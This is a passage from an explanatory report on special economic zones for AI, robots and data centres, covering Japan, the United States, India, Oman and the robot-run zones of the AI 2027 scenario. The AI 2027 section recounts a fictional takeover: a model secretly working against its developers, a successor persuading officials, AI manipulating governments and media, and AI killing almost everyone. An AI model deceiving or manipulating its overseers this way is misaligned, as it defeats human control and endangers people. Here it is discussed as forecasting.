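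Praxis, another would-be network state, has aimed for a new city from early on. Venis reports that its founder announced an interest in building a "crypto-city" in Greenland, at a time when Donald Trump was talking about taking the island over. Crowdfunding would be of little use to Praxis there, because nobody can own land privately and the authorities grant only rights to use it. Praxis would need their permission to build anything, and far more than that to govern a city.

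## Zones for robots and data centres in Japan, the United States, India and Oman

Japanese local governments have asked for far smaller powers than Srinivasan's network state would need. Since 2003 they have obtained relief from specific national rules so that engineers can test robots on ordinary streets. American campaigners want far more, including new cities exempt from state law and much of federal law. India and Oman mainly offer AI companies tax relief. The Japanese zones are for deploying robots, while most of the others are meant to attract data centres.

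### Robots on Japanese streets

In 2003 the legal status of a walking robot on a Japanese pavement was unclear, because the Road Traffic Act set duties for drivers and pedestrians, and a robot was neither. Unusual uses of a road, such as building work or a festival, needed the local police chief's permission, and the police had no settled practice for robots. The Radio Act restricted the wireless links that engineers used to steer a robot or stop it in an emergency. A robot that carried a person could also count as a motor vehicle and so have to meet safety standards written for cars and motorcycles.

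A 2002 law on special zones for structural reform offered a way round such rules. A local government proposes an exemption, and the ministry responsible has to accept it or explain its refusal. Once the ministry accepts, other local governments can apply for the same exemption, and the prime minister approves each plan with the ministry's consent. A national committee later reviews the results, and the government then extends the exemption nationwide, keeps it local or ends it.

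Fukuoka Prefecture and its two largest cities, Fukuoka and Kitakyushu, set up the first robot zone in 2003. A 2015 paper by the legal scholar Yueh-Hsuan Weng and three robotics researchers describes the zone's best-known tests. Between 2004 and 2007, a Waseda University laboratory took two machines onto public roads: a two-legged walking chair that could carry a person, and a humanoid robot. These were the world's first tests of two-legged robots on public roads. One of the researchers, Atsuo Takanishi, led the laboratory, so the paper is not an independent evaluation.

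Osaka, Gifu, Kanagawa and Tsukuba later set up zones too. From 2011 people in Tsukuba rode upright two-wheeled machines such as Segways on wide pavements, which vehicle standards had prevented. *Towards Integrated Governance for Intelligent Robots* (Weng, 2017) reports that the city also got a robot safety testing centre. Weng values the zones because they reveal unexpected risks before a robot goes on sale, but concludes that changing existing laws will not be enough. He wants a separate safety law covering the design, manufacture, sale and use of advanced robots.

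National rules changed slowly. In 2015 the government allowed tests like Tsukuba's in the rest of Japan, and in 2016 it opened radio bands for robots and drones to send video. Since April 2023, companies have been able to run delivery robots on public roads after notifying the authorities, provided the robots meet limits on size and structure, according to the economy ministry's *Automated Delivery Robots to Operate on Public Roads from April 2023* (METI, 2023). Each robot needs an emergency stop button and a mark showing that someone operates it remotely, as Jiji Press' *自動運転「レベル4」解禁 自家用車は対象外* (2023) reports. The same reform created permits for vehicles that drive themselves under set conditions with nobody at the wheel. METI (2023) announced the first approval in May 2023, for a trial in the town of Eiheiji.

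It is unclear how much of this came from the zones. The delivery-robot rules followed talks between METI and industry that began in 2019, and by then companies were also planning street trials outside the zones. Even if the zones deserve much of the credit, the national rule for delivery robots came almost twenty years after the first robot zone.

Japan still uses the method. In September 2026 the government decided to designate 19 municipalities in Tokachi, a farming region of Hokkaido, as a zone for AI-powered agriculture. Jiji Press' *Japan to Designate AI Agriculture Special Zones in Hokkaido* (2026) explains that a robot tractor can work a field alone, but the law requires someone on board when it drives there on a public road. In the zone, tractors may travel empty if they are in a convoy with a manned truck or other manned vehicle. A farmer moving four tractors would need one driver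 instead of four, but a farmer with one tractor would still need a driver. The government will also simplify the rules for spraying pesticides from drones and for building the tractors' communications network.

The convoy rule resembles Britain's Red Flag laws of 1861 to 1896, which Weng uses as a warning against over-regulation. They required three people to operate a steam-powered car, one of whom walked at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Some researchers blame these laws for the British car industry falling behind Germany's and France's. But the escort in Tokachi is part of a trial, and the government can drop it if the tractors prove safe.

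Kitakyushu, part of the original robot zone, is also still testing robots. Fukuoka Now's *Kitakyushu to test an autonomous inspection robot on public streets* (2026) describes a trial that runs until late December on four kilometres of pavement. The trial should help a local start-up develop robots that inspect and repair bridges. Japan's government has begun a wider review of rules that hold back AI and self-driving vehicles, with recommendations due around May 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*. South Korea plans a larger robotics zone where unmanned firefighting robots could use the roads, Asia Business Daily reports.

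### OpenAI's zones and federal land

American proposals have concentrated on construction. In November 2024, OpenAI (2024) called for "AI Economic Zones", which state and federal governments would create together. States would get incentives to speed up permits for AI infrastructure, including solar and wind farms and the restart of unused nuclear reactors. A state that subsidised a project could require that some of the project's computing power go to public universities. Kansas, for example, might set up a centre for applying AI to farming.

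The proposal names no law to waive, so it is closer to a request for faster decisions than to a new legal regime. OpenAI (2025) repeated it the following June and added local governments and industry as partners. McKay reports in *OpenAI Urges Federal Land Use for AI Infrastructure in DOE Proposal* that the company also asked the Energy Department to open federal land to private data centres, again with streamlined permits. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have created any AI economic zones.

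The government did start offering federal land without them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to find or create exemptions from full environmental reviews for large data centres, such as those that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. He also told the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to make suitable sites available. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. A president cannot cancel an act of Congress by order, so these projects still have to comply with laws such as the Clean Water Act.

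A US Geological Survey study identified an area nearly the size of Montana that may be suitable for data centres, according to *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands* (Olalde, 2026). That area could hold more than 10,000 sites the size of Abu Dhabi's campus, though power and water would run out long before land did.

About a dozen Democrats are trying to ban data centres on public land or to investigate whether members of the administration could profit from them. Olalde notes that hundreds of Trump's political appointees, or their spouses, had financial ties to AI companies or data-centre developers. These ties are a good reason to publish the terms of each lease, though they don't show that anyone chose a site for personal gain. A ban would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Members of Congress have also resisted a separate Interior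 Department plan to sell public land, and officials have given few details of it, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration plan to sell public lands draws congressional pushback* (2026).

### Freedom Cities

The Freedom Cities campaign would go much further. Trump proposed up to ten new cities on federal land in a 2023 campaign video, mainly to provide housing. Supporters have since added data centres, biotechnology, drones and nuclear power to the plan. The Frontier Foundation promotes the idea with the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and the Charter Cities Institute. Bloomberg Law's *‘Freedom Cities’ Push on Public Land Gains Viability Under Trump* (2025) reports that the foundation expects each city to need an average of 50,000 acres (about 200 square kilometres), or three-fifths of the area of Shenzhen's original zone.

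A draft Freedom Cities Act would override state law inside each city. Richards (2025), writing for a local paper that opposes the plan, quotes the draft's list of federal laws to be "waived, modified or adjusted". The list includes the tax code, the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act, the Affordable Care Act, the main laws on wages and workplace safety, and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. A board with representatives of the Commerce, Treasury and Interior departments would approve developers and decide which rules to relax, according to Dwell's *"Freedom Cities" Won't Solve the Housing Crisis*.

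The campaign's supporters have different priorities. Lutter's *Freedom Cities* (2025) proposes districts on federal land or on private land whose owners opt in, with quicker or waived NEPA reviews, fast permits and tax incentives. The American Enterprise Institute's *Freedom Cities* (2025) treats a national shortage of four to eight million homes as the main problem, and notes that the country has not founded a major new city since Irvine, California, in 1971. Tom W. Bell, a law professor helping the Frontier Foundation with the legal design, told Bloomberg Law that the cities would be small, "safely-contained experiments in governance".

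Congress could probably do most of this. The Constitution's property clause gives it broad power over federal land, and Andrew Mergen of Harvard Law School told Bloomberg Law that Congress has often exempted projects from environmental laws, though never on this scale. Dwell reports that the draft would also stop residents from voting in state elections, which is on less secure legal ground. In *Evans v. Cornman* (1970), the Supreme Court held that Maryland could not deny the vote to people living on a federal research campus, partly because they were subject to many state laws and taxes. Freedom City residents would be subject to few or none, so a court might decide their case differently and leave them without any say in the government of the state they live in.

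As of early December 2026, the act appears to be only a draft. In 2025 the acting director of the Bureau of Land Management, which controls most of the land in question, said the bureau had seen no specific proposal.

### Sandboxes for a single firm

Sandboxes like the one Delaware officials have proposed for agent-run companies relax rules for a company instead of a place. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a group that campaigns for deregulation, counted 16 states that had tried sandboxes, for all industries or for particular ones.

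Utah set up a regulatory sandbox for AI in 2024. A company tells the state's AI office which rules block its product and what could go wrong. The office and the agency that enforces those rules can then agree to reduce penalties or relax requirements. The original law let an agreement run for a year and be extended once for another year. In January 2026 Utah announced that the start-up Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, to give the state some evidence before the AI worked alone.

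Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. A company would ask the White House science office for relief from specific federal regulations, and the agency responsible would have 90 days to object. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the science office. Waivers would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total. Companies would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, and the science office would tell Congress each year which regulations to change permanently. The bill does not appear to have passed, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

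These schemes suit software better than robots or data centres. Doctronic can serve patients throughout Utah, so a boundary around a few streets would achieve little. A delivery robot shares a particular pavement with pedestrians, who have a stake in the test even if they never buy anything from the company. A sandbox that covers only the firm and its customers can easily leave those pedestrians out.

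### Nava Raipur and Oman

India's first special economic zone for AI is in Nava Raipur, the planned capital of the central state of Chhattisgarh. RackBank, an Indian data-centre company, is developing the zone, and the state's chief minister laid the foundation stone in May 2025. It covers about 2.7 hectares of a slightly larger data-centre park. RackBank promised to invest ₹10 billion (roughly $120 million) and create around 2,000 jobs, including indirect ones.

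Published plans start at about 5 megawatts and rise to 80 or 150. If each advanced chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 5 megawatts would run about 3,300 chips. The company's eventual target of 100,000 chips would need 150 megawatts, which is less than the first stage in Abu Dhabi.

Companies in Indian zones can import equipment free of customs duty and avoid the national sales tax on many purchases, but the zones' income-tax holiday closed to new companies in 2020. In February 2026 the national government proposed a different tax holiday, lasting until 2047, for foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from data centres in India. It applies anywhere in India, so a company could get it in Mumbai or in Gujarat's planned AI region at Dholera as easily as in Nava Raipur.

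Oman's AI zone relies on similar incentives. Its 2025 law on special economic zones and free zones allows full foreign ownership and income-tax exemptions of up to 30 years. Omani zones have also usually set lower quotas for hiring citizens than the rest of the country. But a quota based on a company's workforce would create few jobs in an AI zone. With a 20 percent quota, a data centre with 50 employees would have to hire ten Omanis. Oman would gain more from a fee for each megawatt, or from a promise of computing power for its universities like the one OpenAI suggested for American states.

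No reliable public figures appear to show how much computing power either zone was running by early December 2026, so the promised investment and jobs remain unconfirmed.

### Testing one rule or waiving many

| Scheme | What it relaxes | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's robot zones | Named road, radio and vehicle rules | National government, at a local government's request | In use since 2003 |
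| Utah's AI sandbox | Named rules for one company's product | State AI office and the agency concerned | In use since 2024 |
| Proposed federal sandbox | Federal regulations that a company names | The agency, with appeal to the White House | Bill |
| OpenAI's AI economic zones | Slow permits, with no law named | State and federal governments together | Proposal |
| Freedom Cities | State law and many federal laws | Board from three federal departments | Draft bill |
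| Nava Raipur and Oman | Mainly taxes and import duty | National governments | Established zones, output unclear |

Japan's method produces evidence about a particular rule. If Tokachi's driverless tractors cross public roads for two years without an accident, other farming regions have good reason to ask for the same exemption. If a tractor hits a cyclist, officials know which exemption to reconsider. A Freedom City would change taxes, labour law, environmental law and land ownership all at once. If it prospered, it would be hard to tell which change had helped, or whether a good location was the main reason, as it may have been in Shenzhen.

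It would also be harder to end. Officials can stop a robot trial quickly, but the owners of a city's homes and factories would demand compensation. Bell's description of the cities as contained experiments would be more convincing if the plans included an end date, a measure of success and a public report.

Supporters of the broader approach can reasonably reply that several rules often block the same project, so removing only one may achieve nothing. For example, a tractor that may legally drive itself on the road is still useless if its owner cannot build the radio network to supervise it. Japan dealt with this in Tokachi by relaxing a small group of related rules. A data centre might also need quicker decisions on its grid connection, backup generators and building permit, but it seems unlikely to need an exemption from the minimum wage.

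Local government also has more say in the Japanese approach than in the Freedom Cities draft. Japanese municipalities ask the national government to relax national rules in their area, so their elected officials have to defend the request. Under the Freedom Cities draft, a developer would apply to federal officials, and the state would lose most of its power over the site whether or not it agreed. Bell told Bloomberg Law that the state would have almost as little power there as it has over a military base, although the federal government would pay it to maintain the surrounding infrastructure.

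### How much permits slow AI down

There is strong evidence that rules delay the use of robots and driverless vehicles. Japanese farmers already had self-driving tractors, but the law required a person on board whenever one used a road. Similarly, a driverless bus saves no labour if the law requires a driver on board. Such rules themselves stop people from using the technology, even if there are good safety reasons for them.

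The case is weaker for data centres. OpenAI pointed to roughly 1,300 gigawatts of American solar, wind and storage projects waiting for grid connections, about equal to the capacity of all the country's existing power plants. But developers apply for many more projects than they intend to build, and only about a fifth of those that applied between 2000 and 2018 were running by the end of 2023. Most of the wait is also for engineering studies and new power lines, which a special zone cannot provide by decree.

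Full environmental impact statements under NEPA took an average of 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018. But the law applies only when a federal agency has to make a decision, such as leasing land or funding a project, so many data centres on private land never need such a review. A Freedom City would therefore waive a requirement that often exists only because its developers chose federal land.

xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis shows how quickly a company can build without a zone. In 2024 xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in an empty factory in 122 days. It got round the slow grid connection by bringing in gas turbines, which it ran without air permits at first.

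Supporters have proposed a Freedom City in Deschutes County, Oregon. Phil Chang, a county commissioner, told Bloomberg Law that land was available and that the main obstacles to housing there were missing infrastructure, expensive materials and a lack of workers. Another commissioner, Patti Adair, thought a Freedom City could work there but might conflict with protection of the sage grouse, a threatened bird.

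### Power, water and safety next door

The Memphis turbines stood near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood where the air was already polluted. Residents and civil rights groups objected, and in July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines, with limits on their emissions. By then xAI's data centre had been operating for about a year, and its neighbours had been breathing exhaust on which no regulator had set limits.

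Data centres can raise electricity costs far beyond the zones that host them. PJM runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, D.C., and pays power plants to be available when demand is high. Its independent market monitor calculated that data centres, including ones not yet built, added $9.3 billion to these payments for the year from June 2025. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people in the region, although businesses pay part of it. Higher payments should eventually attract new power plants, but households pay more until then.

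Water is a more local problem. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Data centres that recirculate their cooling water use far less, but they often use more electricity. Much of the land that supporters have proposed for Freedom Cities is in dry parts of the West, and Dwell lists access to water among the critics' main concerns. It also reports worries that small nuclear reactors in some of these cities could endanger people outside them.

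Bell told Bloomberg Law that people harmed by pollution from a Freedom City would have grounds to complain. But a right to complain after the damage protects people much less than a permit that limits pollution beforehand, especially neighbours who cannot vote in the city or afford a long lawsuit. A fairer design would keep every rule that protects people outside the city and relax other rules only where the risks fall on people who have agreed to them.

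States can protect other electricity customers without banning data centres. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved terms that make large new data centres in one utility's area pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This makes households less likely to have to pay for power lines built for a data centre that leaves early. State regulators could apply such terms to a Freedom City that bought electricity from an outside utility, but they might have little power over one that built its own gas plant, even if the exhaust reached a neighbouring town.

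## Robot-run economic zones in the AI 2027 scenario

Japan's robot zones and the proposed Freedom Cities relax rules for people who use AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, released in April 2025, describes a far more extreme kind of zone, where AI plans production and robots build more robots. It is a fictional account, told in dated episodes, of how AI might overtake people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors offered it as their best guess about the future. Its zones depend on an argument about how quickly machines can copy themselves, which readers can test separately from the story.

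### Zones in the race and slowdown endings

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American AI company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. The story's first enclave is a huge, heavily guarded data centre that China builds at the Tianwan nuclear power plant in 2026. China sends over 80 percent of its new chips there.

In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their most capable model is working against them. A committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings, and the United States and China create special economic zones in both.

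In the race ending, the committee keeps the model, and its more capable successor persuades American officials that they need new weapons quickly. The two governments waive red tape in the zones and let AI act as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who lost their jobs to AI move in for very high pay and build factories, with AI instructing them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity.

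In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, researchers shut down an AI model and build a safer one, but the rivalry with China continues. OpenBrain starts by buying car factories to convert to robot production. The United States makes about a million cars a month, and *AI 2027* estimates that converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
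|---|---|---|
| Zones begin | 2028 | Announced in February 2028, running by May |
| A million robots a month | By the end of 2028 | Projected for mid-2028 |
| Who controls the AI | Nobody, though officials think they do | A small committee, some of whose members might seize power |
| Later growth | New zones worldwide in late 2029, then factories in areas where people live | Robots become common, with no mention of zones spreading worldwide |
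| What happens to people | AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030 | Many live on a basic income, and inequality soars |

The zones start at least as fast in the ending where people survive as in the one where they don't. The endings differ in whether the AI that plans the zones shares its makers' goals.

Kokotajlo gave a gentler picture in an interview for a New York Times column, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). If the next few years went well, he said, most people's lives might stay largely the same while robot factories in nearby special economic zones made everything they needed. He was unsure even of that, and thought people might be dead if things went badly. In the slowdown ending, AI and robots soon do almost everything, which suggests that work would change even if the rest of life stayed largely the same.

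The same column quoted Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as saying the forecast did not seem "grounded in scientific evidence". AI has since advanced very quickly in software, which makes the first half of the scenario look more plausible than it did. The zones appear in the second half, which depends on factories, mines and power plants.

### How the authors have changed their dates

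In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note explaining that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year for AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Their median dates, which they thought equally likely to be too early or too late, were somewhat later.

They have since published regular updates for an earlier milestone, when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His co-author Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In its next update, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

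In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, this time as a recommendation. In it, superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040 through what Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a "verified slowdown". In *AI 2027* the zones follow superintelligence by a few months, so without the delay they would now appear in about 2030 or 2031.

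Even under the recommended slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year and only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in their introduction to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

*AI 2027* basically agrees with the short treatment of the subject in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Two months after *AI 2027*, Davidson and Hadshar set out the argument at greater length in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They call it a rough research note and are less confident in it than in their usual research.

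The explosion begins with AI directing human labour. AI monitors workers through cameras and microphones they wear, advises each of them and reorganises whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double what each worker produces, and that better-run organisations could triple output again. Office workers who have lost their jobs could double the manual workforce. Together these multiply output by 12, which they round down to about 10. The gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. The workforce factor looks weakest, since twice as many workers sharing the same machines would produce much less than twice as much unless they worked extra shifts.

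The zones in *AI 2027* start in this stage, so they attract many workers. For a while, they would provide jobs as Shenzhen did.

Robots then gradually replace the workers. Once a group of factories can together make every machine the group contains, the supply of workers no longer limits growth, and robots build more factories, which build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots could at first double in about a year.

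The third stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build larger things. Small objects are generally quicker to make, and bacteria can double in hours. Davidson and Hadshar prefer to compare such machines with animals that have brains. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the limit on doubling time.

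This comparison with fruit flies shows that fast replication is physically possible, but not that machines able to build a power station could replicate as fast. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* says that almost nobody is estimating how long even very capable AI would need to develop new physical technologies. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* argues that, because of its energy needs, a self-copying factory run on solar panels would have a longer minimum doubling time than the article supposes. At sunny sites, today's panels take roughly six months to a year to generate the energy used to make them. A solar-powered zone therefore could not double in weeks without much better panels, though a doubling time of a year might still be possible.

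### Where the one-year doubling time comes from

| Basis | Calculation | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| American manufacturing in 2022 | $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines ÷ $2.6 trillion of value added a year | About 2 years, or 1 year or less with AI management |
| A humanoid robot paying for itself | $100,000 cost ÷ $240,000 of work a year | 5 months, or about a year once new factories are included |
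| Weight of a car factory | Over a million tons of cars a year from a lighter factory | Under a year |
| Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars | Past growth in production | About 2 years |

The first two calculations are Davidson and Hadshar's. The manufacturing figure assumes that factories use all their output to expand. Davidson and Hadshar think that AI management could then make growth two to four times faster, and that working day and night would outweigh the cost of labour. But manufacturers buy ore, electricity and transport from other industries, whose mines, power plants and railways are not counted in the $5.4 trillion. A zone that had to double those as well would probably grow more slowly.

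The robot calculation starts from an American labourer who earns $40,000 a year. A robot that works round the clock and is twice as productive does the work of six labourers, worth $240,000 a year, and so earns back its cost in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years, because a growing zone must build new factories and hurried construction costs more. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would do the design and management cheaply. However, millions of robots would drive down the price of manual work, so each robot would take longer to earn back its cost.

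Davidson and Hadshar give a doubling time of about one year in their main text, but "on the order of a few years" at the end of their appendix, after adjusting for real-world conditions. One to a few years is therefore a fairer summary of their evidence than one year.

The car factory comparison comes from a footnote by the AI Futures Project. Tesla's plant in Shanghai makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The AI Futures Project scaled up the weight of the Empire State Building by floor area and concluded that the plant probably weighs well under a million tons, so it probably makes more than its own weight in cars each year. This shows how quickly a plant can assemble things, but the steel, glass and battery materials in those cars come from other factories and mines, which a zone that copied itself would also have to copy.

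Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper with experience. Based on other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings and the first doubling took a year, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. Any number of doublings would fit within six years, so some physical limit would have to stop the process.

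### When a zone would overtake the rest of the economy

Let Z be the zone's starting size and H the size of the rest of the economy, with doubling times of dz and dh years. After t years the zone has grown to Z × 2^(t/dz) and the rest to H × 2^(t/dh). The two are equal when

t = log2(H/Z) / (1/dz − 1/dh)

The numerator is how many doublings behind the zone starts, and the denominator is how many doublings it gains on the rest each year. A zone with 1 percent of the total starts 6.6 doublings behind, because the rest is 99 times larger. If the zone doubles every year and the rest doubles every 20 years, the zone gains 0.95 doublings a year and is as large as the rest after seven years.

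| Zone's doubling time | Zone starts at 0.1% of the total | Zone starts at 1% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 year | 10.5 years | 7 years |
| 2 years | 22 years | 15 years |
| 5 years | 66 years | 44 years |

With a one-year doubling time, a zone that starts ten times larger is only three and a half years ahead. Doubling every two years instead of every year delays a zone that starts at 0.1 percent by nearly 12 years. Most disagreements about robot zones are therefore about the doubling time and how long growth could continue at that rate.

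Trade would also help the rest of the economy grow. If cheap machines from the zone let the rest double every five years instead of every 20, a zone that started at 1 percent and doubled every year would take 8.3 years to match the rest in size, instead of seven.

Shenzhen is a reason not to assume that fast growth will continue. Its economy doubled every 2.9 years between 1980 and 2008, but it still makes up less than 3 percent of China's economy, because the rest of the country also grew quickly and Shenzhen slowed as it got richer.

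*AI 2027*'s figures don't fit its final chapters well. It says that growth speeds up about 32-fold (1.5 orders of magnitude), which would shorten a 20-year doubling time to about 7.6 months. At that rate, production would rise from a million robots a month at the end of 2028 to about four million a month by March 2030. The zones would by then have made perhaps 45 million robots in total, compared with the more than 280 million road vehicles that Americans own. To fill zones around the world and large parts of the ocean by that date, as in the story, the robot economy would need to grow many times faster or consist mostly of things other than robots.

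### Factories, gearboxes and repairs

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, gives a more cautious estimate of how quickly robot production could grow. It estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoids, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, in 2025. That is already about four million robots a month, but the scenario's million a month is a much harder target because it covers humanoids, self-driving vehicles and assembly equipment.

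Denain and Rivière imagine that demand jumps suddenly at the end of 2027. They think that by the end of 2030, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. In *AI 2027*, the zones make 12 million robots a year, of several types, by the end of 2028.

One constraint is the reducer, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, and current supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Manufacturers could plausibly increase supply 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand were high enough.

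Factories also take time to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, and new plants in the West usually take two years or more. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. In the slowdown ending, the zones are operating about three months after they are announced. The AI Futures Project assumes that superintelligent planners could convert industry about five times faster than governments did in the Second World War.

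Land for assembly would be easy to find. Denain and Rivière calculate that assembling ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory floor, or roughly 10 square kilometres. That is 3 percent of the area of Shenzhen's original zone, though the suppliers would need much more land.

These estimates assume human managers and leave out robots that help build other robots, so they don't refute *AI 2027*. They do show how much the scenario's speed depends on AI removing delays that experienced manufacturers still face.

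The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks the delays will be much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, debate when AI could keep itself running and growing if every person died. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

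Lee's best objection concerns repairs, since a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is useless however cheaply a factory can make it. Davidson and Hadshar's one-year estimate does not subtract machines that wear out. A stock that doubles every year grows at a continuous rate of 69 percent. If its machines last two years on average, it also loses 50 percent a year, leaving net growth of 19 percent and a doubling time of 3.6 years. A zone at 1 percent would then need 29 years to overtake the rest instead of seven. With machines that last ten years, however, the doubling time would rise only to 1.2 years.

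Lee also points out that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory exists only in the heads of its staff. Cotra replies that chips are so scarce that companies have a strong reason to train AI on that work, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Cotra thinks poor control software holds robots back more than poor bodies do. Recent progress in AI strengthens that reply but doesn't address hardware limits such as how long motors last.

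### Materials and energy from outside

A zone can trade, so it does not have to be self-sufficient. The AI Futures Project expects trade to help most at the start, when the zone is small and can buy or dismantle equipment that people have already built. The benefit shrinks as the zone's needs approach what the rest of the world can supply. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile that still needs a person on site for the few tasks robots can't do. A zone could pay that person, but the mine might not be able to double its output every year.

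Davidson and Hadshar reply that resource shortages have never capped economic growth for long, because people used less, found substitutes or mined more efficiently. That is weak evidence about a zone whose economy doubles every year, since those earlier economies mostly grew by a few percent a year. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to find new deposits and send mining robots to the seabed.

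How much the time needed to open a mine limits a zone's growth depends on the zone's size. If a new mine takes three years to open, a zone that doubles every year has to start building mines for eight times its present needs. A small zone might meet that demand by outbidding other customers, but a zone that already used a tenth of the world's copper would need 80% of the current world supply three years later.

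A small, fast-growing zone would soon need more electricity than solar panels on its own land could supply. A site that began with one gigawatt and doubled every year would need 32 gigawatts after five years, which is more generating capacity than the whole UAE has added since 2013. In a sunny place, solar panels yield very roughly 20 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night, so 32 gigawatts would take about 1,600 square kilometres, nearly five times the area of Shenzhen's original zone. The zone could instead import electricity or use nuclear plants.

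### Buyers and neighbours

At first the zones in *AI 2027* need few consumers, because they mostly make equipment for themselves and weapons for the two governments. But investors will eventually want income from customers outside the zones, and prices fall when supply grows quickly. If a zone sold 100 times as many machines at a tenth of the price, its revenue would grow only tenfold. A zone could therefore produce more machines than the rest of the economy years before it earned more revenue.

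Neighbours may try to stop a zone well before then. In the story, the robot economy grows too fast to avoid polluting. AI 2027 acknowledges that the economy's spread into populated areas would once have met resistance, but by 2030 AI has so much influence over governments and the media that it easily gets permission. In the slowdown ending, most of the public wants AI to stop, but the zones open anyway because each government fears the other.

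Military rivalry can override local objections, so the robot-run zones in AI 2027 are conceivable. But the scenario leaves opponents very little time to act. Residents of Memphis challenged the turbines at a single data centre, and opponents of a robot zone could use courts, elections and strikes while the factories were being built. For the zones to be finished on schedule, the government would have to ignore this opposition, or AI would already have to be very good at persuading people.

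### Whether governments would use a boundary at all

A government that wants a robot economy can use a bounded zone to waive building and safety rules there without changing them elsewhere, keep dangerous machines away from homes, and guard its secrets. Kokotajlo's picture of ordinary life beside the zones depends on the robot economy staying inside them.

The fastest way to start would be to use existing car plants, but they and their suppliers are spread across many states. Officials would have to draw dozens of small zones around them or relax the rules for particular companies. The United States converted its industry in the Second World War through national controls rather than special zones. Concentrating the factories would also make them easier to attack, which is why the UAE is considering spreading out its AI campus.

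China might find zones more practical, because it has used them for decades and can build a factory in six to nine months. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses whether authoritarian governments could lose the race to build advanced AI but win the industrial race that follows. If they did, democratic governments would have a strong reason to remove their own restrictions nationwide.

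Governments could also limit the growth. Davidson and Hadshar say that none of their stages is inevitable, because people may choose not to expand beyond a certain point. In *AI 2040*, according to a footnote that a reader quotes under the announcement, governments negotiate severe limits on robot production, and world output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. At that rate, output doubles roughly every 16 months. Governments would find it harder to agree on a cap on the number of robots than on a zone's boundary, but the cap would still work if robots left the zone.

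## What enclaves and host states can give and deny each other

The robot-run zones in *AI 2027* open because two rival governments want them. The real zones in the earlier cases also needed a government, at least for defence and permission to live there, and those with many advanced chips usually needed a foreign supplier too. A zone and its host each control things the other wants, so the terms between them depend largely on which could manage longer without the other.

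### The cases side by side

| Case | Role for AI | Who granted its autonomy | Who supplies power, chips and protection | Who can close it | Has anyone tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
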